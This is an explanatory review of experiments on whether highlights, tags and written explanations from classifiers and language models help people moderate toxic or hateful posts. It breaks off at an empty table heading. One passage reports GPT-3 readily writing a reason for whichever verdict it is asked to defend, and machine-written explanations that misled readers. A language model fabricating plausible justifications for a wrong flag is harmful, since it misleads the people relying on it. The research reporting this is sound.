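Few moderators would suspect "the" or an exclamation mark from one highlighted tweet, and even people who build classifiers can overlook a pattern when they see only a few examples. In a small experiment with film reviews, the same researchers planted misleading words in the training data and asked nine graduate students to find them from ten misclassified reviews. The students identified 31.6% of the planted words when integrated gradients highlighted the reviews, and 47.0% when they saw highlights on the influential training reviews.

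Attribution scores can also help to pick out biased decisions for an audit. Wang and colleagues sorted 4,000 decisions by a language model on comments that mention race by the size of the gradient on the identity term. They then replaced the group in each comment with another. The model's confidence changed by an average of 5.02 points in the half with the largest gradients and 0.09 in the other half. A much larger language model, asked directly which decisions relied on bias, picked out 399. The first model's confidence changed by 4.42 points in those, but still by 2.35 in the ones the larger model judged unbiased.

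The same scores were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several classifiers. Swapping the groups mentioned in a few hundred comments and comparing the classifiers' scores before and after worked better, and usually took less computation. A platform that already stores its highlights could still count how often each word is the top highlight in flags that reviewers overrule. If "Muslim" is the top word in 15% of those flags but only 2% of the ones reviewers uphold, the platform should investigate. The count will miss the bias if reviewers also uphold the mistaken flags.

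## Do plain highlights help reviewers judge correctly?

A useful highlight helps reviewers follow the classifier when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which is called appropriate reliance. Reviewers who agree with the classifier more often are not necessarily relying on it more appropriately. Most participants in the experiments that test this were crowd workers, and only some of the texts were the kind that moderators review.

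### Guessing what other people would call toxic

The experiment closest to moderation is in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (2020) by Carton, Mei and Resnick, who also added the adversary to the word-selecting classifier. Because toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, they based the correct answers on crowd ratings. They had 54 crowd workers rate each of 96 comments from Wikipedia discussions, and sorted the comments into four levels by the share of raters who called them toxic: up to a quarter, up to half, up to three quarters, and more. Then 480 other workers each read 48 of the comments and guessed the level of each, earning a base payment plus five cents for every correct guess.

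The model chose the right level for 86% of ordinary Wikipedia comments, so workers could have done well by copying it, and anything that made it more persuasive would have looked helpful. Carton and colleagues therefore picked comments so that the model was right on only half of them according to older ratings. It was right on 37.5% according to the new ratings. They also warned the workers that the model was not entirely reliable.

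Each of the six groups of 80 workers saw a different screen. The highlights came in three versions, none of them made by masking. The full version marked everything the word-selecting model selected as toxic, and the partial version marked only the most toxic passage. The keyword version marked words with large weights in a much simpler classifier, regardless of context.

| What the workers saw | Correct level | Guess too low | Guess too high | Seconds per comment |
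|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Full highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and full highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
| Prediction and partial highlights | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
| Prediction and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |
| (The model by itself) | 37.5% | 39.6% | 22.9% | |

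When workers could see the classifier's prediction, adding full highlights changed their accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. Carton and colleagues had recruited enough people for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, so a large benefit is unlikely. The result is compatible with a true gain or loss of about 3 points, which would amount to 30,000 decisions a day on a platform that makes a million. Workers who saw only the comment were the most accurate, but their small lead could be due to chance.

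When workers saw the model's prediction, they chose the same level as the model 53.5% of the time, up from 43.2% without it. Their accuracy rose on comments where the model was right and fell where it was wrong. Full highlights left the agreement rate almost unchanged, at 53.3%, and workers were no better at telling when to ignore the model.

### What people overlook

Highlights did shift people's mistakes toward underestimates. Among workers who saw no prediction, highlights raised the share of guesses that were too low from 27.6% to 35.3% and lowered the share that were too high from 17.9% to 13.3%. Over 48 comments, that is almost four more underestimates and about two fewer overestimates.

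Carton and colleagues call these figures false negative and false positive rates. But in each row of the table, the two rates and the accuracy add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so the two rates must count every guess that was too low or too high. A guess that 60% of raters would object to a comment, when 90% did, would count as a false negative. So the rise to 35.3% doesn't mean that workers passed that many more toxic comments as harmless.

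Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the marked words and overlooked the rest, which they call errors of omission. If only "idiot" is marked in the invented comment "Fine, idiot. I know which school your daughter goes to.", a hurried reader may see a mild insult and miss the threat. Workers questioned marked words more readily than the absence of marks, which supports this explanation. With highlights, they tended to agree less with predictions that a comment was toxic and more with predictions that it was harmless, for which the model usually marked nothing.

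The experiment did not track where people looked, however, so overlooked text is a likely but unproven explanation. The effect was also weaker when workers could see the prediction, with underestimates rising only from 31.5% to 33.7%, which could easily be chance. Moderators may be closer to the workers who saw the prediction, since they usually know that a post in their queue has been flagged.

If the explanation is right, the method used to choose the words matters a great deal. Carton and colleagues' model learned to select all the toxic content it could find, whereas leave-one-out can leave two redundant insults unmarked. A reviewer who trusts unmarked text could then miss more toxic content, but this experiment did not test highlights of that kind.

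### Two seconds saved

The clearest benefit was speed. Workers took 11.87 seconds per comment when they saw only a prediction, 9.95 seconds when they also saw highlights (16% less), and 10.16 seconds when they saw neither. The prediction slowed them down, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion, and the highlights did little more than make up for the delay. Adding highlights could therefore save time on a platform that already shows reviewers a prediction, but probably not much on one that doesn't.

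Carton and colleagues note that the delay may have been useful, since it forces people to work through a disagreement with the model. Their data support this only weakly, because the slower workers were not measurably more accurate.

Keyword highlights did about as well as the full version on every measure. This fits the results of the Toxic Spans competition, where a simple word list came close to the best systems. However, the workers had few chances to benefit from a better method, because the model predicted that roughly half of the comments were harmless, and all three versions marked little or nothing on those. The similar results are therefore weak evidence that a platform may as well use a list.

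The study has other limits. Its participants had no training or rulebook, and they saw each comment without the conversation around it. The highlights used one colour and one shade, so they didn't show how important each word was or which words made a comment seem harmless. The comments were far more toxic than a random sample and the model was far less accurate than usual, which may have made participants trust it less than a moderator would trust a good classifier.

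### When agreeing is enough

Other experiments have found large gains from highlights. In one of the best known, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), crowd workers tried to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. The real ones came from TripAdvisor, and the fake ones from people paid to write them. Unaided workers were right 51.1% of the time, which is about chance, while a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word was right on 87% of the same reviews.

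Each group of 80 workers got a different kind of help. Some saw a heatmap, which highlights the ten words with the largest weights in darker or lighter blue.

| Help from the classifier | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 51.1% |
| predicted label | 61.9% |
| predicted label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| predicted label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| predicted label and a note that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

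Showing workers the heatmap with the label raised their scores by 10.6 points over the label alone. This is weaker evidence for highlights than it seems, because replacing the heatmap with a sentence about the classifier's accuracy raised scores slightly more, and that sentence contained no information about the review. All these workers would have done better by copying the classifier every time.

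Some arithmetic helps to explain this. When there are only two possible answers, a person is right either by following a correct prediction or by overruling a wrong one:

accuracy = p × F + (1 − p) × O

Here p is the classifier's accuracy, F is the share of its correct predictions that the person follows, and O is the share of its wrong predictions that the person overrules. Appropriate reliance means that F and O are both high. Now suppose a highlight makes people 10 points more likely to follow any prediction, right or wrong. F rises by 0.10, O falls by 0.10, and accuracy changes by

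(2p − 1) × 0.10

If the classifier is right 87% of the time, this is a gain of 7.4 points, even though people have become no better at recognising its mistakes. The gain falls to zero if the classifier is right half the time, and becomes a loss if it is right less often than that.

Lai and Tan also report that workers with the label and heatmap followed the classifier 78.7% of the time and were right 72.5% of the time. For these figures, the formula gives an F of about 0.79 and an O of about 0.26, meaning that workers followed about 79% of the correct predictions and 74% of the wrong ones. If they had followed 78.7% of the predictions at random, they would have been right 71.2% of the time, so nearly all of their accuracy came from agreeing with a good classifier.

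Lai and Tan coloured randomly chosen words for another group to test whether people respond to the content of a highlight or just to its presence. Those workers followed the classifier 73.4% of the time, significantly more than workers who saw the label alone, so even meaningless highlights increased trust. The real heatmap was more persuasive than the random one, so the choice of words also had some effect.

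Statements about accuracy had a similar effect. Lai and Tan falsely told some workers that the classifier was right only 50% of the time, which should have given them no reason to follow it. These workers still followed the classifier more than people who saw no accuracy figure, and so did significantly better. The effect disappeared when the statement added that the classifier was correct "5 out of 10 times".

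Without the predicted label, highlights raised accuracy only slightly, and even this gain may have depended on the three training examples. One was a fake review with the word "my" highlighted many times, and a participant described looking for reviews with the same pattern. Applying a rule learned from an example is a reasonable use of highlights, but someone has to teach the rule first.

### Highlights against a confidence score

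Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the same weakness across earlier research. They collected eight studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In all of them, the AI alone did better than the people it was helping. Four of the eight report accuracy in percent or as a fraction:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
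| Fake hotel reviews, one study | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Fake hotel reviews, a later study | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Guessing a person's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrition of meals | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In each case, leaving the person out would have made sense if accuracy were the only concern. Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so each could correct the other and blindly following the AI brought little benefit.

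Two of the study's tasks used highlights. Crowd workers read either 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews and decided whether each was positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, while people in pilot tests were right on 87% for beers and 85% for books. The highlights came from LIME, so this is the most direct evidence on masking-based highlights, although the texts were not abusive. About 100 people took part in each condition. They earned a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying the AI.

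Workers who saw the AI's answer and its confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, which was better than the AI alone and better than the 82% that unaided workers achieved in the main experiment. When the screen also highlighted the words behind the answer, accuracy was 88%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The book reviews showed the same pattern.

On the beer reviews, highlights helped workers slightly when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. But on the book reviews, highlights raised workers' accuracy by 5% in the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect this happened because most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious. After catching a few, workers may have learned to trust the AI less, and more of them reported ignoring it. If so, highlights are least harmful when the AI's errors are easy to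 see, which is also when reviewers need the least help.

Confidence was hard to beat because it helped separate the AI's correct answers from its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues divided the 50 reviews at the AI's median confidence. The AI was wrong on one of the 25 reviews in the more confident half and seven of the 25 in the other half, so a worker could accept nearly every confident answer and save careful reading for the rest. The researchers had first used separate data to adjust the confidence scores, because the raw scores were a poor guide to how often the model was right. A platform that shows reviewers unadjusted scores may not get the same benefit.

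The researchers also tried to reduce blind agreement by highlighting evidence for both answers in two colours. In one version, the second colour appeared only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with its uncertain answers, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve, since a person who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer. Accuracy also didn't rise when one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand, which suggests that LIME's choice of words isn't the only problem.

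Participants learned after every review whether they had been right, which probably helped them by giving them a chance to discover the AI's weak points. Moderators seldom get such quick feedback, but they see the same classifier's mistakes for months, while these workers spent about 13 minutes on the task.

### Predicting the classifier, or writing rules for it

People can learn something from highlights without making better decisions. For *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) showed crowd workers texts with the most relevant words highlighted and asked them to guess the classifier's answer. The results correlated moderately with faithfulness tests that delete words, so highlights that score well on such tests also tend to help people guess the classifier's answer, though other factors also influenced people's judgements.

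A moderator already knows the classifier's answer and has to decide whether it is correct. Bansal and colleagues warn that tasks in which people guess the classifier's answer can be misleading about how well explanations support decisions. For example, someone may correctly predict that a classifier will flag any post containing a slur, but still not know whether the slur in a particular post is an attack or a quotation.

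Highlights might instead help people learn when to trust a classifier. Lai, Carton and colleagues tested this with 240 crowd workers in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022). Each worker chose at least ten keywords, and the classifier could report only comments that contained one of those keywords and that it classified as toxic. Lai and colleagues call this conditional delegation. It resembles the keyword rules that volunteer moderators on Reddit already write, except that those rules report every comment containing the chosen word.

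A good keyword can be an inoffensive word like "you", which worked well on Wikipedia comments because the classifier was good at detecting when it was part of a personal attack. To find such keywords, the workers searched real comments and looked at the classifier's predictions. One group saw only the predictions, another also saw highlights, and a third saw both plus a list of the 15 words that appeared most often in the highlights. A fourth group wrote ordinary keyword rules without the classifier.

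The keywords made the classifier more precise, meaning that a larger share of the comments it reported were toxic. Precision improved on Wikipedia comments, which the classifier had been trained on, and also on Reddit comments, which were not in its training data. But people who saw highlights did not choose significantly better keywords than those who saw only the predictions.

People who saw the list of 15 words produced more rules per minute than those who saw only predictions, apparently because they took keywords straight from the list. On Reddit, however, their rules as a set were less precise than those of people who had seen only predictions, and less precise than ordinary keyword rules. The list accurately reflected what the classifier used, but only six of the 15 words would have made the classifier more precise on Reddit. For example, one common swear word was listed because the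 classifier often relied on it, but it made a poor rule because Reddit users also swear when they are being friendly.

The researchers had also tried a version of their classifier on a real Reddit community, where it reported comments to the moderators. The moderators asked them to switch it off because it reported too many harmless comments. That trial did not include highlights or delegation rules, but it suggests that working moderators have little patience for false positives.

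### Wrong reasons for the right words

A faithful highlight can still mislead someone who misunderstands why the word matters. *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) describes classifiers that learned to tell positive from negative Amazon product reviews. "Problems" was a sign of a positive review, because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". In reviews of car parts, "fit" was a sign of a negative review, because buyers expect a part to fit and mention it mainly when it doesn't.

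Qu and colleagues picked words like these and asked 300 people which way each one pointed. Those who relied only on intuition were right half the time, no better than guessing. They had been given words chosen for being puzzling, so this does not show how often people misread highlights in general. Participants also saw each word without the review around it, whereas a moderator who sees "problems" highlighted in "no more problems" has a better chance of understanding it.

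Showing participants a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word led to more correct answers, but they did not find the chart significantly more helpful or trustworthy than no help. Adding example reviews or typical phrases to the chart gave the best results overall. Average confidence stayed near the middle of the scale in every group. People who were guessing felt about as sure as people who had evidence, so a moderation team could not rely on its reviewers to notice when they had misread a highlight.

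The problem also arises with randomly chosen words. Qu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schuff and colleagues highlighted random words in reviews and presented them as the reason for a classifier's answer. Participants made up explanations for why those words mattered, all of which had to be wrong.

Moderators may be especially prone to finding plausible reasons for odd highlights. When a masking program marks "the" or "you" in a hateful tweet, an experienced reviewer can probably explain it, for example by saying that "the" makes a group sound like a single mass. But the classifier may have relied on the word because of an accident in the training data. Once reviewers have a plausible explanation, they no longer treat the highlight as a warning sign. They would uphold the flag and trust the classifier more, when the odd highlight should have made them trust it less.

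Qu and colleagues used a language model to estimate which sentiment people would expect each word to convey. Across 600 words, its estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with people's answers. A platform might use the same technique to find highlighted words that are likely to puzzle its reviewers, then show the reviewers a few past posts containing each word and the decision on each post.

### Agreement and approval are not accuracy

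Some studies of moderation tools reach more favourable conclusions, but they measure other things. In *Exploring Intensities of Hate Speech on Social Media*, Geleta, Eckelt and colleagues built a dashboard that shows a post, a suggested label, the classifier's confidence, similar posts and a heatmap based on Shapley values. Forty volunteers, 34 of them students, acted as moderators in English or German. Some used the dashboard, while others saw a label from a person, from the AI, or from a person who had revised the AI's label.

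In German, dashboard users agreed with the suggested label 76% of the time, more than any other group. Geleta and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations improve decisions. But the German classifier was only 68% accurate at separating hateful from other posts in its own test. If it did about as well on the posts in the study, dashboard users accepted a wrong label in at least 8 of every 100 answers. The higher agreement could therefore mean that the dashboard made people more credulous. In English, agreement was highest in the group whose labels a person had revised, not among dashboard users. With 40 people spread over four groups and two languages, these differences could easily be due to chance, and the dashboard had too many other features to attribute any effect to the heatmap.

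Other researchers have asked people whether they like such tools. *Design Principles for User Interfaces in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Wright, 2022) summarises a project in which Christian Meske and Enrico Bunde designed a screen that explains why a system classified a post as hateful. They revised it over three rounds, with feedback from people who had moderated social media, then from nearly 200 participants, and finally from a larger group. Most practitioners found it useful. Their opinion matters because moderators may well ignore a tool they dislike, but the ratings do not measure whether anyone made fewer mistakes.

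In Bansal and colleagues' experiment on beer reviews, 70% of people found the AI's help useful when it came with handpicked highlights that adapted to its confidence, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. But the people who saw highlights were no more accurate. A platform that chose its review screen by surveying staff might therefore pay for highlights that change only how people feel about the classifier.

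Mahlow (2026), in *Factors That Matter*, reviewed the research on how people and machines share moderation decisions and identified 14 factors that affect whether human involvement is meaningful. He still considers the influences on the quality of these decisions insufficiently understood. One reason is that researchers seldom get to study professional moderators, and none of the accuracy experiments above did. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, measured how fast real moderators worked. Generic explanations did not change their speed, and the moderators often ignored them.

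## Do labels or written reasons help more than plain highlights?

A highlight on the word "plague" shows a reviewer where to look, but not what is wrong. A designer can add that information by labelling the highlighted words, for example as a "dehumanising comparison", or by writing a sentence about what the post implies. Researchers have tested both with people who judge hateful or toxic posts. They compared labels and written reasons with unmarked posts, and sometimes with random marks, but not with plain highlights, so any ranking of the three has to draw on separate studies.

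### Twenty-five moderators at Snapchat

The generic explanations that professional moderators tended to ignore were one of three displays in the experiment by Calabrese and colleagues. They recruited 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat, a messaging and social media app. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each display:

- the post alone
- the post with the policy rule it supposedly broke
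- the post with tagged passages.

For the post "immigrants are parasites", the policy display would quote a general rule against dehumanising speech. The tagged display would mark "immigrants" as the target and as a protected characteristic (a trait the policy protects, such as origin or religion), and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. No moderator saw the same post twice, and the order of the displays varied from person to person.

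| Compared with the post alone | Average change per post | Moderators who sped up | No clear change | Moderators who slowed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy rule | +0.02 seconds | 20% | 52% | 28% |
| Tagged passages | −1.34 seconds | 36% | 52% | 12% |

The tags saved 7.4% of the 18.14 seconds that moderators spent on an average post, or about 18 minutes out of four hours over 800 posts. Allowing for chance, the true saving is probably between 0.7 and 2.0 seconds per post. This is small compared with the differences between moderators. When they saw only the post, the fastest averaged 6.58 seconds and the slowest 45.03.

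Accuracy did not clearly change with either display. With the post alone, moderators scored between 73% and 92%, but these figures are hard to interpret because Calabrese and colleagues checked the decisions against labels from crowd workers. A platform would normally treat its moderators' decisions as the correct ones. Someone who scored 73% may have read the policy differently from the crowd workers, so the study is better evidence about speed than about accuracy.

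In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags, and 60% said they had used them consistently. Only 8% said they had used the policy rule consistently, while 80% had looked at it only when in doubt. That makes sense for people who know the policy by heart, since they learn nothing new from a quoted rule but can use a tag to find the relevant place in the post. Some moderators complained that they still had to read the whole post for context, although a platform worried about missing threats would probably want them to.

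### Three moderators who slowed down

The three moderators who slowed down with tags were all among the nine who started the experiment with the tagged posts. Of the other six, two sped up and four showed no clear change. Of the 16 who saw the tags later, seven sped up and none slowed down.

Calabrese and colleagues suspect that the moderators needed time to get used to the posts, whatever the display. The posts came from a research collection, and 48% of the moderators said the posts differed from their usual work, for example in slang and topics. If the moderators did need time to adjust, tags probably slow down fewer than 12% of people, and the 36% includes some who only benefited from practice. But practice doesn't explain everything, because the moderators who slowed down with the policy rule had seen it either first or last.

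The average saving is more dependable than these percentages. Tags came first for nine moderators and each of the other displays came first for eight, so any effect of order should nearly cancel out or, if anything, work slightly against the tags.

### Tags without a classifier behind them

People had written the tags by hand for PLEAD, a research collection of 3,535 posts. The best model available for this kind of tagging reached an F1 of only about 53%, and Calabrese and colleagues argued that a model with so many errors would reveal little about how useful correct tags are. They used the human tags and simulated a much better model:

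| Share of posts | Did the post break the policy? | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | yes | correct |
| 10% | yes | wrong |
| 10% | no | wrong, suggesting a violation |

They edited the wrong tags by hand to make them believable. In one harmless post, someone repeats an insult against women and answers "Shut up". The correct tags mark "Shut up" as a rejection of the insult, and the wrong version leaves that tag out.

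Moderators were not measurably less accurate on harmless posts with wrong tags. This is encouraging, although each moderator saw only 80 such posts per display. Hateful posts with wrong tags are a weaker test because the wrong tags still pointed to the right verdict.

The question of faithfulness doesn't apply to these tags, because there was no classifier for them to explain. They showed why a post broke a rule, which may differ from why a classifier would flag it. The 7.4% saving therefore indicates what a platform might gain from a very accurate tagging model, not whether masking produces useful highlights. The 53% figure dates from 2022, and newer models may well do better, but researchers would need to measure how those models' tags affect moderators.

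### What random tags reveal

In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) tested model-generated tags. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the training texts, and a smaller model learned to produce similar labels. Intent tags marked passages as derogation, a threat, incitement to a hate crime, a negative comparison or general hostility. Group tags marked mentions of groups, including slurs.

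The participants were 100 people from Clickworker, a crowdsourcing platform. The paper calls them moderators, but they are more like the crowd workers in other studies than like Snapchat's staff. Each judged about 63 posts. Five senior moderators had chosen the posts beforehand, keeping only those on which at least four of them agreed.

| Display | Accuracy | Seconds per post | Usefulness of highlights, 1 to 5 |
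|---|---|---|---|
| Post alone | 67% | 27.0 | |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.3 | 3.81 |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 38.3 | 2.69 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34.1 | 3.46 |
| Random group tags | 64% | 39.5 | 2.54 |
| Classifier's confidence | 71% | 31.8 | |
| Random confidence | 67% | 33.7 | |

Random tags are a valuable control because they keep the colours and the extra reading but remove the information. If a study compares tagged posts only with unmarked ones, better results might come from people paying more attention to a marked screen. Lai and Tan had found that even a random heatmap can increase trust in a classifier. In this study, results were 13 points better with the real intent tags than with random ones, and random tags did no better than no tags, so the gain must have come from the information in the tags.

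Random intent tags also added 11 seconds per post, compared with six for the real ones. People apparently spent time trying to understand the marks, and needed less time when the marks made sense. But participants who saw highlights also had to rate them, and if the timer was running during the rating, some of the extra seconds came from that. This could be one reason tags slowed these participants but sped up Snapchat's moderators. Another is that the moderators already knew the policy's categories.

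Group tags barely improved on showing the post alone. If the roughly 6,300 decisions were split evenly across the displays, a gap of up to about four points could easily be due to chance. Readers hardly need a tag to notice that "refugees" are a group, but the tag "threat" adds an interpretation of the sentence.

An intent tag also nearly gives away the answer. Every intent category is a form of hate speech, so a participant could do well by choosing "hate speech" whenever a tag appeared. The tags would then work partly like predicted labels, with the same risk when the prediction is wrong. Carvallo and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for posts with wrong tags, so their results don't show whether people could overrule those tags.

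Two of the paper's headline figures need care. It reports that people with intent tags outperformed the classifier by 12.9%, but this is a relative figure:

(79 − 70) / 70 = 12.9%

The difference is nine percentage points. Similarly, the 41% increase in perceived helpfulness compares the rating of 3.81 with the 2.69 for random tags. It is a little worrying that meaningless tags scored as high as 2.69 out of 5. Participants also rated the classifier's certainty about the same whether they saw its real confidence (3.08) or random numbers (3.12). Confidence scores did help in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, where participants found out after every review whether they had been right.

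### Sentences that spell out a stereotype

When Snapchat's moderators were unsure in their regular work, it was usually because of slang, unknown words or symbols, or missing cultural context. A sentence can explain the term or supply the context, which a tag can't do. It can also describe a stereotype that a post implies without using any offensive word.

In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested written explanations with 454 crowd workers. In one example post, the writer tells someone to let "one of the boys" carry something too heavy for her. According to the explanation, the post targets women and implies they are physically weak.

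Everyone judged the same 30 posts, choosing one of four levels for each, from allowing the post to blocking it. Ten posts were easy, ten were toxic in ways people could easily miss, and ten only looked toxic, like a furious complaint about the rain. The researchers found the 20 hard posts among those that a toxicity classifier had misclassified. One group of workers saw expert explanations, which the researchers wrote, and another saw explanations from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model.

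| What the workers saw | All posts | Hard toxic | Hard harmless | Easy | Median seconds per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post alone | 61.8% | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 10.6 |
| Name of the targeted group | 61.7% | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 14.6 |
| Machine-written explanation | 61.8% | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 15.0 |
| Expert explanation | 66.5% | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 14.9 |

Expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 points on the hard toxic posts and 7.7 points on the hard harmless ones. Machine-written explanations raised it by 2.4 points on the hard toxic posts, a gain that could be due to chance, and lowered it by 2.1 points on the hard harmless ones. They did not improve accuracy overall, and workers took about 40% longer per post.

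Workers who saw only the group's name took nearly as long as those who saw a full explanation. More of them found the task mentally demanding, at 56% compared with 41% of those who read either kind of explanation. Zhang and colleagues infer that they were thinking harder, since one or two words take almost no time to read. The group's name did little for accuracy, as with Carvallo and colleagues' group tags. People can see from the name that something may be wrong, but they have to work out what it is.

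GPT-3.5 correctly explained only 60% of the hard toxic posts, and its wrong explanations misled workers. One post jokes that in Alabama a dating site and a family-history site are the same, implying that people there marry their relatives. GPT-3.5 explained it as a joke about two unrelated websites. Only 39.8% of the workers who read this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw the post alone. When GPT-3.5's explanation is correct, it can help as much as an expert's. On a post that denied a transgender woman's gender, GPT-3.5's correct explanation raised the share of workers who judged the post correctly from 39.7% to 60.2%, and the expert's explanation raised it to 58.1%.

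The expert explanations had an unfair advantage because the same team chose the correct answers and wrote the explanations, which therefore always supported the official answer. The gain shows that a correct reason persuades some people, but not that they can tell a good reason from a bad one. Many weren't persuaded. When Zhang and colleagues merged the four levels into "toxic" and "not toxic", workers with expert explanations got only 64.1% of the hard toxic posts right. Some may have understood the implication but disagreed that it was toxic.

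The workers' opinions didn't reflect the quality of the explanations either. About 77% of those given machine-written explanations said they became more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78% of those given expert ones.

### Reasons for either verdict

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, studied the explanations a language model gives for wrong labels. They took 100 tweets from HateXplain and prompted GPT-3 to explain why each was hateful and, separately, why it was not. One tweet suggests banning Nazis before worrying about the writer's own tweets. GPT-3's explanation for the hateful label was that the tweet played down the severity of Nazi ideology, while its explanation for the non-hateful label described the tweet as a simple suggestion.

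A platform can create the same situation by accident. If it flags a harmless post and then asks a language model why the post breaks the rules, the model is likely to produce a reason.

The 2,400 respondents rated how hateful a tweet was, from 1 to 5. Three people rated each tweet with each kind of explanation.

| What the respondents read | Tweets labelled normal | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
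| Tweet alone | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Reason why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Reason why it is not | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both reasons | 3.14 | 3.97 |

For tweets labelled normal, the average rating differed by 0.91 depending on which verdict GPT-3 was told to defend. This was slightly more than the 0.80 difference between the average ratings of normal and hateful tweets shown without an explanation.

Wang and colleagues also report that explanations caused people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified when the majority answer differed from that of a separate group who saw no explanation. HateXplain's annotators had been divided on half of these tweets, so some answers would have changed even without explanations, and the study had no second group without explanations to measure how many. The shifts in average ratings are better evidence that the explanations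 swayed people.

Showing both reasons brought the averages almost back to where they were without explanations. With short reasons, the majority answer still changed for many individual tweets. Longer reasons that went through the tweet step by step led to fewer changes. But a pair averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 respondents didn't scroll to the end. Reading a pair at 240 words a minute takes 43 seconds, more than twice as long as a Snapchat moderator spent on a whole post.

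### Newer experiments with language models

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested a shorter version of this two-sided approach. Their 450 participants played users reporting illegal posts and were not moderators. European law requires platforms to let users submit such reports, which must give reasons. Each participant reviewed 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose which provision of German law an illegal post violated.

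One group saw a single suggested provision with a short reason, and another saw arguments for and against several provisions. For each participant, the assistant was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

| Display | Correct when the assistant was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several provisions | 82.0% | 74.0% |

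The two-sided display scored at most a few points lower than the single suggestion when the assistant was right and 28 points higher when it was wrong. By these figures, the single suggestion gives better results overall only if the assistant is right more than about 86% of the time. The median decision took 236 seconds with the two-sided display and 204 seconds with the single suggestion when the assistant was right.

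The most harmful errors were near misses, such as suggesting the law against inciting crimes for a post that incited hatred. Participants more often noticed suggestions that had nothing to do with the post. The arguments helped most with near misses, which are probably also the errors a good language model would make most often. However, the comparison covers only the two illegal posts, so it doesn't show whether such arguments would prevent a harmless post from being removed. The arguments didn't improve the reasons people wrote in their reports.

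Studies of other tasks mostly find that giving people a single reason makes them more likely to follow a model, whether or not it is right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found this for answers to general questions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions, did not change accuracy, and made decision times longer and less predictable.

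*LLM-Mediated XAI Explanations* (2026), however, reports that a language model's explanations helped people judge possible misinformation faster without making them rely too much on the model. The quality of the explanations may account for the difference. In *Seeing the reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the reliability of a model's reasoning affected people doing fact-checking tasks, while how it was presented on screen had no significant effect.

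A bad reason can be well written, which makes it harder to spot. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated a system's explanations of hate speech. They rated the content lower when an explanation supported a wrong flag, but the text could still be fluent. They also noted that some explanations exaggerated how toxic a post was. The annotators had been asked to judge the explanations, but a moderator with a full queue has little time to do that.

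### Pointing out what the recommendation missed

The most promising recent result comes from explanations with a different purpose. An ordinary highlight marks evidence that the classifier has already used. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a language model to point out evidence that a recommendation had missed. They defined the value of a cue as

best accuracy possible with the recommendation and the cue − best accuracy possible with the recommendation alone

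A cue that only repeats the grounds for the recommendation has a value of zero, however important those grounds are.

The study tested the cues on 232 people, who judged whether conversations between a person and a chatbot were toxic. The recommendation came from one demographic group of annotators, and the correct answer was the majority view of all annotators. Participants were right 49.8% of the time with the recommendation alone and 60.9% with the added cues. When they instead saw the prediction of a strong model trained on the same task, they were right 48.2% of the time, although that prediction contained more useful information than the cues. Cues from another method, which didn't account for what the recommendation already covered, also failed to help.

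An accuracy of 60.9% is still low for a choice between two answers, and the recommendation came from people, but the same principle could work with a classifier. If "plague" triggered a flag, the screen could highlight the writer's earlier sentence about an actual outbreak of disease. Masking can sometimes find such words through their negative attribution scores, but if the classifier ignores the context, a separate model has to find them.

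### Accuracy, time and harm

| Form | Accuracy | Time | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
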